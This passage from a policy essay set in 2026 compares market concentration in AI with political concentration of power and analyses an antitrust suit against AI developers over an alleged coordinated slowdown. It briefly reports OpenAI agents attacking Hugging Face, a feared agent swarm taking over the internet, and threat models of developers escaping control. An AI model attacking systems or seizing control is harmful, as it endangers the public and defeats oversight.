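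The Israeli entrepreneur Eran Shir raised a similar objection to Amodei without mentioning the market. In 瓦砾村夫's translation, he asks why people who are best at training models should also be best at deciding how society uses them. Shir would take Amodei's case more seriously if Anthropic handed those decisions to a public committee of experts and representatives. That would change who makes the decisions but not Anthropic's sales.

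### Where the confusion comes from

Arguments about one are applied to the other partly because people use "concentration" and "centralization" for sales, technical capability and authority alike. Patel (2026) introduces a podcast interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, with the line "Every force is screeching towards centralization." The forecast in the interview is that the two companies will outbid everyone else for computing power. "Two companies will control most of the world's AI computing" would be a clearer way to put it, because it is still worrying but doesn't sound as if it is also about government.

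The word "power" is just as ambiguous. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* criticises Anthropic for suddenly changing its rules, including a new requirement to keep Fable 5 usage data for 30 days. It then calls the June export controls "an even greater demonstration of power", as if the two differed only in degree. But a customer who disliked the data rule could buy from OpenAI instead, while Anthropic could not avoid the controls by choosing another government.

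In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) asks who gets access to AI, who gets to build it, who gets to participate and who gets to decide. These questions can have different answers. For example, thousands of companies could build AI in a country where one person decides how the police use it.

Another cause is that companies are easy to count. Kahn replies to Sacks that food regulation hasn't ended competition among restaurants: "There’s more than 3,000 restaurants in San Francisco." This is a reasonable reply to the claim that regulation eliminates competition, although an AI model costs far more than a restaurant. It doesn't address the claim that AI is "too powerful to centralize", because even a city's only restaurant couldn't do much to its neighbours.

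"Capture" can also mean either capturing a regulator for profit or capturing the state. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The harm he named was damage to start-ups, which is capture for profit. In August 2026 he repeated the charge while warning about centralised power, which sounds more like capture of the state. Capture for profit can happen without capture of the state. MTS Live describes New York's taxi industry as having captured its regulator so thoroughly that a licence became "a kind of heritable peerage", but the licence holders had only a very valuable right to carry passengers and never governed the city.

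Existing law gives people a reason to describe political worries as market worries. Antitrust has statutes, agencies and a century of cases, while no agency has the job of preventing an AI company or a president from gaining unaccountable power. Karpf, whose main concern is the lack of outside control over the industry, cites Lina Khan's view that the FTC "could be much more aggressive". The FTC can act against deceptive claims and illegal mergers, but it was not designed to find out whether a model secretly obeys its developer's chief executive. Even the debate over whether developers may slow down together is now partly about an antitrust waiver.

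People who complain about political pressure can find it hard to get a court ruling. Platformer describes a lawsuit that Republican attorneys general led against the federal government over its pressure on social media companies. The Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, partly because they couldn't prove that the pressure had directly caused the removal of their posts. The Court therefore never decided how much pressure the government may apply. Customers who were overcharged can prove their loss more easily because they have a record of what they paid.

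Finally, many of the speakers have something to gain. A company gets little sympathy for saying that a rule would cost it money, so it helps to say that the rule threatens freedom. Baker was an early investor in SpaceX, which now competes with Anthropic in AI. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* mocks Sacks for worrying about regulatory capture while he was both a technology investor and a government official.

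Anthropic has interests too. In July, when it refused to sign Nvidia's letter supporting open-weight models, critics including Sacks accused it of using safety to defend its business model. According to Axios's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei asked instead for tighter chip controls on authoritarian states, a crackdown on training models from competitors' outputs, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models. The first two would certainly disadvantage Anthropic's Chinese rivals, but they could also be good security policy. A speaker's interest is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it can't show that the argument is wrong.

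### Mistakes in both directions

People often wrongly treat the entrenchment of a few firms as proof of coming tyranny. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept new airlines off the major American routes for decades, and passengers paid higher fares as a result. The established airlines gained a comfortable position and some influence over their regulator, but never the power to ignore a court. An AI licence that similarly shielded OpenAI and Google from new competitors would be a bad law, and its opponents could say so without predicting a dictatorship.

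The opposite mistake is to treat competition as proof that political power isn't becoming concentrated. Douglas answered Baker's rumour partly by saying that AI was the most competitive market in the world, with the largest companies all trying to sell smarter and cheaper models. That competition is good evidence that Anthropic can't charge what it likes, but we can infer little from it about the models Anthropic hasn't released.

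Low prices are even weaker evidence now that open-weight models can keep prices low almost on their own. Patience (2026), in the newsletter *Patience on AI*, writes that these models "don’t need to win market share to set the price". Open-weight models put no such price pressure on a stronger model that a developer keeps in-house.

Some models, such as secret military ones, never reach a market, so they have no price or market share. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Amodei says his main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or deep repression. He says it is irrelevant to this danger whether the government releases the model's weights or American businesses use it.

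Baker gave another example, perhaps unintentionally, when he wrote that a few months earlier he had seen nationalisation as the main risk for Anthropic. If the government took over Anthropic and kept selling Claude on the same terms, market shares would not change, but the president could gain control of one of the world's strongest models overnight.

Revenue can mislead in either direction. The essay *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* suggests tracking a company's revenue growth as a sign that it may be moving beyond anyone's control. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months, which looks alarming on this measure. By October its growth had slowed, according to Patience. Yet METR found that autumn that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so anyone watching only revenue would have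 relaxed at the wrong time.

### When the step is sound

Sometimes a more concentrated industry really would lead to more concentrated political power. Suppose a critic says that a licensing law would allow a few developers to coerce the public. The conclusion follows if four further claims are true:

- The law is what narrows access. Without it, more organisations would have AI of similar strength.
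- The remaining developers' AI is strong enough to replace or overpower the people who could refuse them.
- Nobody else can get comparable AI, or combine against the developers, in time to resist.
- No independent court, inspector or legislature can find out what the developers are doing and stop them.

The third claim is about speed, which market shares don't measure. The essay on escape velocity argues that an organisation becomes unstoppable if it gains power faster than its opponents can recognise the threat, agree on a response and carry it out. Napoleon's conquests, for example, slowed enough for his enemies to form a coalition. The United States and the Soviet Union, though bitter ideological enemies, had time to unite against Nazi Germany.

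Two licensing laws can both delay a leading developer's sales but have opposite effects on its power. Suppose the leader needs ten months with a new model to put itself beyond challenge. Its rivals and the government need four months to notice, four to agree on a response and four to act, so they will be two months too late. If a licence makes only the leader wait 90 days before using the model internally, the leader needs 13 months and its opponents have a month to spare. If the licence delays only the release, and outsiders therefore notice the model three months later, they will be five months too late.

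A comment on the essay gives another reason why size could become more dangerous. Large organisations usually grow clumsy because their members misunderstand or distrust one another. Copies of one AI model might cooperate much better than people do, and better than models from different companies, so a leading developer could keep growing without this disadvantage. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about future AI systems and can't be inferred from today's market shares.

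Another possible link is governments' economic dependence on their citizens. In his reply to Baker, Douglas posted a passage in which Amodei warns that democracy may stop working if wealth becomes so concentrated that a few people control policy and ordinary people have no economic leverage. Governments now need their citizens to work and pay taxes, and citizens can strike. If AI did most of the work and a few companies paid most of the taxes, a government could ignore nearly everyone else. Market concentration could then lead to political concentration, but only if AI replaced most human labour, and licensing five developers would not cause that by itself.

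The reassuring inference that many rivals mean safety also needs extra premises. The rivals' best internal models must be about as good as the leader's, and the rivals must be independent of the leader and of each other. They must also be free to help people the leader or the government threatens. Ten developers competing to serve a president nobody can remove would fail this last condition, even if their models were equally good and they had no shared owners.

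With these premises added, Baker's argument works against a licensing law under which officials choose the three companies allowed to train frontier AI, keep their reasons secret and allow no appeal. It doesn't work against a law that tests every sufficiently strong model within 30 days, gives independent auditors access from the first day of internal use and lets a developer challenge a refusal in court. The second law might still drive a small developer out of business, and the developer's customers might then pay more.

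## The 2026 antitrust dispute over a coordinated slowdown

In September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to improve their models more slowly. The companies' leaders had called for a slowdown in the name of safety. A slowdown could also change how much power those leaders have over everyone else, but an antitrust court can rule only on its effect on competition.

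### From an open letter to a lawsuit

A developer that slows down alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as the main obstacle, because many people in the industry wanted to slow down but no company could risk going first.

On 28 July employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon more than 1,300. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked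 Washington to Slow AI Down*. They did not promise to slow down themselves.

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up AI research and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

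Amodei's plan had three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators continuous access, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, which it could take alone. The second requires competitors to coordinate, which Amodei recognised was legally difficult. He wanted the government to mediate the discussions or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

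Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals the same day. Two days later Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to begin. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, as Stan (2026) recounts in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The subscribers filed their suit on 18 September.

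The Trump administration was hostile to the idea. David Sacks had already attacked proposals for an AI regulator in August, calling it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. In posts that Fortune (2026) reported, he warned that models would wait in long queues for approval while China went ahead. In September, Trump rejected the new calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

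The companies also took their request to Congress and federal regulators. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, they wanted a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, which is much more than a waiver for safety conversations. By calling the bid "moat-digging," the administration was accusing the companies of seeking lasting protection from competitors.

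### How a court finds an agreement

The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that customers get less for their money if models improve more slowly than they would under competition. This fits the consumer welfare standard, under which a loss of quality counts as harm. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

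Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Since almost any contract restrains trade a little, courts have read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. The subscribers have to prove that the companies made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably. To get damages, they also have to prove that the agreement cost them money.

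Proving the agreement may be the hardest part. Anthropic can slow down as much as it likes on its own, and OpenAI can read Amodei's essay and independently decide to do the same. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough alone.

A court can infer an agreement without a signed contract or a secret meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two Texas cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to make rival cinemas charge higher prices. Each distributor could see from the letter that the other seven had received it. They largely did as he asked, and the Supreme Court held that this was enough to show an agreement, because each had joined a plan that it knew depended on the others taking part.

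The subscribers similarly allege that Amodei's essay invited an agreement and that his competitors' replies accepted it. Their complaint cites no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

A case about airline baggage fees helps the companies more. In 2008 AirTran's chief executive told investors that the airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but would rather follow Delta than lead. Delta announced a fee about two weeks later, and AirTran followed within days. Passengers sued, but the courts ruled for the airlines because the evidence was consistent with each airline acting in its own interest.

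The claim of an agreement looks fairly weak on the public evidence. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported a slowdown in general, but did not publicly commit to delaying a particular model or cutting spending by a particular amount. The request for a waiver is ambiguous, since a careful company would ask for one before making an agreement. Lehane's statement helps the subscribers more, because several weeks of private work could have produced specific terms. But the companies may have been working on shared safety tests, which needn't slow anyone down.

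The loss is also hard to prove, because the subscribers would need to show how good the models would have been without the agreement. They sued only six days after Amodei's essay, when a slowdown had had little time to affect any product. If they could prove that a slowdown made a subscription worth $1 a month less to 10 million people for six months, the loss would be $60 million and triple damages would be $180 million. To get an order against future coordination, they would need to show only a threatened loss.

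No ruling in the case appears to have been reported by early December, which isn't surprising for a suit less than three months old.

### Why safety is a weak defence

If the companies did make an agreement, the court would have to decide how closely to examine it. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason. The plaintiff first shows that the agreement harms competition, and the defendants can then show that it also benefits competition. The plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have had the same benefits.

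Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning a court won't consider any justification for them. Price-fixing is the usual example, and agreements to limit output normally are too. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a formal pause could be illegal per se because developers would be agreeing not to develop and release products. The agreement alleged in *Buist* is less specific, and slower improvement isn't quite the same as fewer sales, so a court might apply the rule of reason instead.

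Even then, the companies couldn't simply argue that racing to build AI is dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers tried a similar argument in 1978. Its ethics code banned engineers from competing on price for a job, and it claimed that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so an industry couldn't defend an agreement by arguing otherwise.

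The companies could instead try to present safety as a benefit to competition. For example, hospitals might not buy AI because they can't tell which models are safe. If developers agree on a common test, hospitals can compare their products and may buy more of them. This argument works for a test, but it is much harder to make for a delay that leaves every hospital with an older model.

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the risks are catastrophic and mostly fall on people who are not the companies' customers. But he doubts this would reassure a company's lawyers, who have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by state attorneys general.

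He also shows that the legal risk depends on how a pause works. He discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and the others stop work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is low, but developers have little reason to trust each other to stop. If they all sign a contract to stop, the pause is more credible but may be illegal per se. Each could instead make a separate contract with the same auditor, which is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still stop its competitors' work.

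An effective pause needs commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating. Unfortunately for the developers, these are also excellent evidence of an agreement.

### Companies may lobby for rules that hurt rivals

Competitors have much more freedom when they ask the government for a rule. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), trucking companies sued railways over a publicity campaign against trucks. The railways had helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier truckloads. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't forbid companies to seek laws together, even if they want to harm their competitors, because such a ban would interfere with the right to petition the government.

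*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) applied the same principle to requests to government officials. Large coal companies and a union had asked the Secretary of Labor for a minimum wage that smaller mines would struggle to pay. The Court held that this request was lawful even if it was intended to eliminate competition. The resulting Noerr-Pennington doctrine has an exception for shams, such as a series of baseless lawsuits that a company files only to burden a competitor.

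The doctrine therefore protects most of the requests Anthropic and its rivals have made to Washington. In June Amodei asked for mandatory tests of frontier models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Even if the critics were right about the motive, the request would normally be lawful. The same is true of the July letter and of asking for an antitrust exemption. The subscribers in *Buist* say they don't object to the companies asking for either regulation or an exemption.

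Private standards are different, even if governments often adopt them. Makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its model code, which many states routinely made law. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to treat the steel companies' conduct as lobbying, because the association was private and many of its voting members had a financial interest in the result. If four AI developers wrote a pacing standard and began to follow it, they couldn't rely on the Noerr-Pennington doctrine just because they hoped Congress would copy it.

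Antitrust law thus gives the companies a reason to prefer licensing to a pact. They might have to pay triple damages for a joint 90-day delay, even if it shuts out nobody, but they can safely lobby for a licence that would exclude every start-up.

### Exemption or guidance

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. They accept some safety talks and propose a way to structure them until the federal government provides better leadership. They have good reason to be suspicious, because an agreement to slow down would reduce the pressure to spend money on the next model. Amodei also wrote that developers could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Offering that assurance is a sensible way to get rivals to cooperate, but members of a cartel want the same assurance.

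Felstead would allow more cooperation without a general exemption. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), he suggests that the Department of Justice and the FTC explain which kinds of cooperation they would accept. The agencies had guidelines on cooperation between competitors until they withdrew them in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into new guidelines.

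A company can also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which explains how the department would treat a specific plan. ProMarket recommends this to companies that are jointly using Mythos to find software flaws, to keep their coalition from becoming a front for a cartel. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the department's antitrust division, was already concerned about collaboration in April. He wanted the United States to be an AI "giant" without illegal information-sharing between companies, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

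Even if the Department of Justice promises in a guidance letter not to sue, private customers and state attorneys general still can. A favourable letter therefore wouldn't have prevented *Buist*, though it might have helped the companies persuade a judge. The companies need a statute to protect an agreement from private lawsuits.

Congress could adapt existing laws. One has courts judge joint research projects under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests extending it to restrictions that are temporary, open to review and clearly linked to a safety problem. Another law, from 2015, exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyberattacks. A similar exemption for AI would let developers warn each other about a dangerous ability, but wouldn't by itself let them agree to stop work.

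In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, especially if the agencies answered companies' questions promptly, but warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. At least one other was willing to consider an exemption, fearing a slippery slope if companies coordinated without one.

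Another panellist objected to an exemption because the developers had shown they couldn't be relied on to prevent harm. The panellist wanted the government to regulate AI in advance instead, which could include requiring a licence. Someone can therefore oppose a private slowdown on antitrust grounds and still support a compulsory one.

For shared tests and warnings about dangerous models, agency guidance seems better than an exemption from Congress. It could greatly reduce the developers' legal risk, and the agencies can change it more easily than Congress can repeal an exemption. But guidance isn't enough for a binding agreement to slow down, because millions of customers could still sue the developers.

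### What an antitrust court cannot weigh

The effect of a joint delay on exclusive access depends, as with a licence, on whether the delay covers internal use. Suppose the four companies agree to release their new models 90 days late. One version of the pact could let them use the models internally in the meantime, while another could bar all use for those 90 days and have outside evaluators check the computer logs.

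The public waits equally long under either pact, but the first gives company insiders much longer exclusive access. The second is clearly safer if the worry is that a few people could use a powerful model against everyone else. But it could look worse in an antitrust case because it also delays the companies' research and therefore their next products.

A judge who noticed the difference would have no accepted way to consider it. Under *Professional Engineers*, the companies couldn't justify a loss of competition by showing that a pact reduced their political power, and the subscribers couldn't win by showing that it increased that power without harming competition. One of the Chamber's panellists welcomes this limit, warning that judges who considered safety might have to consider many other social and economic goals.

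A government could impose the same 90-day wait by law. Felstead notes that developers who stop because a statute requires it are complying with the law and not conspiring. Amodei moved in this direction in November, when he proposed a compulsory wait before new models could help with AI research. Stanton reports that he also warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves.

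The table compares three ways to impose the wait.

| | Who decides how long it lasts | Who has to wait | How someone could challenge it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private pact | The companies | Companies that join | Customers or governments sue the companies |
| Pact with an antitrust exemption | The companies, within its limits | Companies that join | Depends on the exemption |
| Licence | Officials, within the statute | Every developer the law covers | Developers sue the authority |

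Customers could lose as much under a licence as under a pact, but they could no longer sue the companies for agreeing to the delay. This makes a licence more dangerous in one respect, because an antitrust case is of little help if officials extend the delay to punish a developer or to keep a model for their own use.

A private pact leaves the decision to a few executives whom the public can't replace, but companies outside the pact can keep working. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, for example, criticised rival developers' talk of "doom" on the day his own chief scientist signed the July letter. If Meta stayed out, the pact could reduce the leading companies' advantage over it, while a licence that delayed every company equally would preserve that advantage. Whether a narrower lead makes the public safer depends on how carefully Meta uses its extra time.

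A private pact is also harder to enforce than licensing rules. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Members of a pact could threaten to resume the race if one of them cheated, but they couldn't expect a court to enforce an illegal agreement. A licensing authority could fine a company that cheated or order it to stop using the model.

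An exemption could give officials nearly as much leverage as a licence. Suppose the president can withdraw it at any time, and the companies have already spent a year coordinating. If withdrawal exposed them to triple damages for that year, the president could use the threat of withdrawal to demand help with surveillance. Congress could prevent this by protecting everything the companies did while the exemption was in force and letting a court review any decision to end it.
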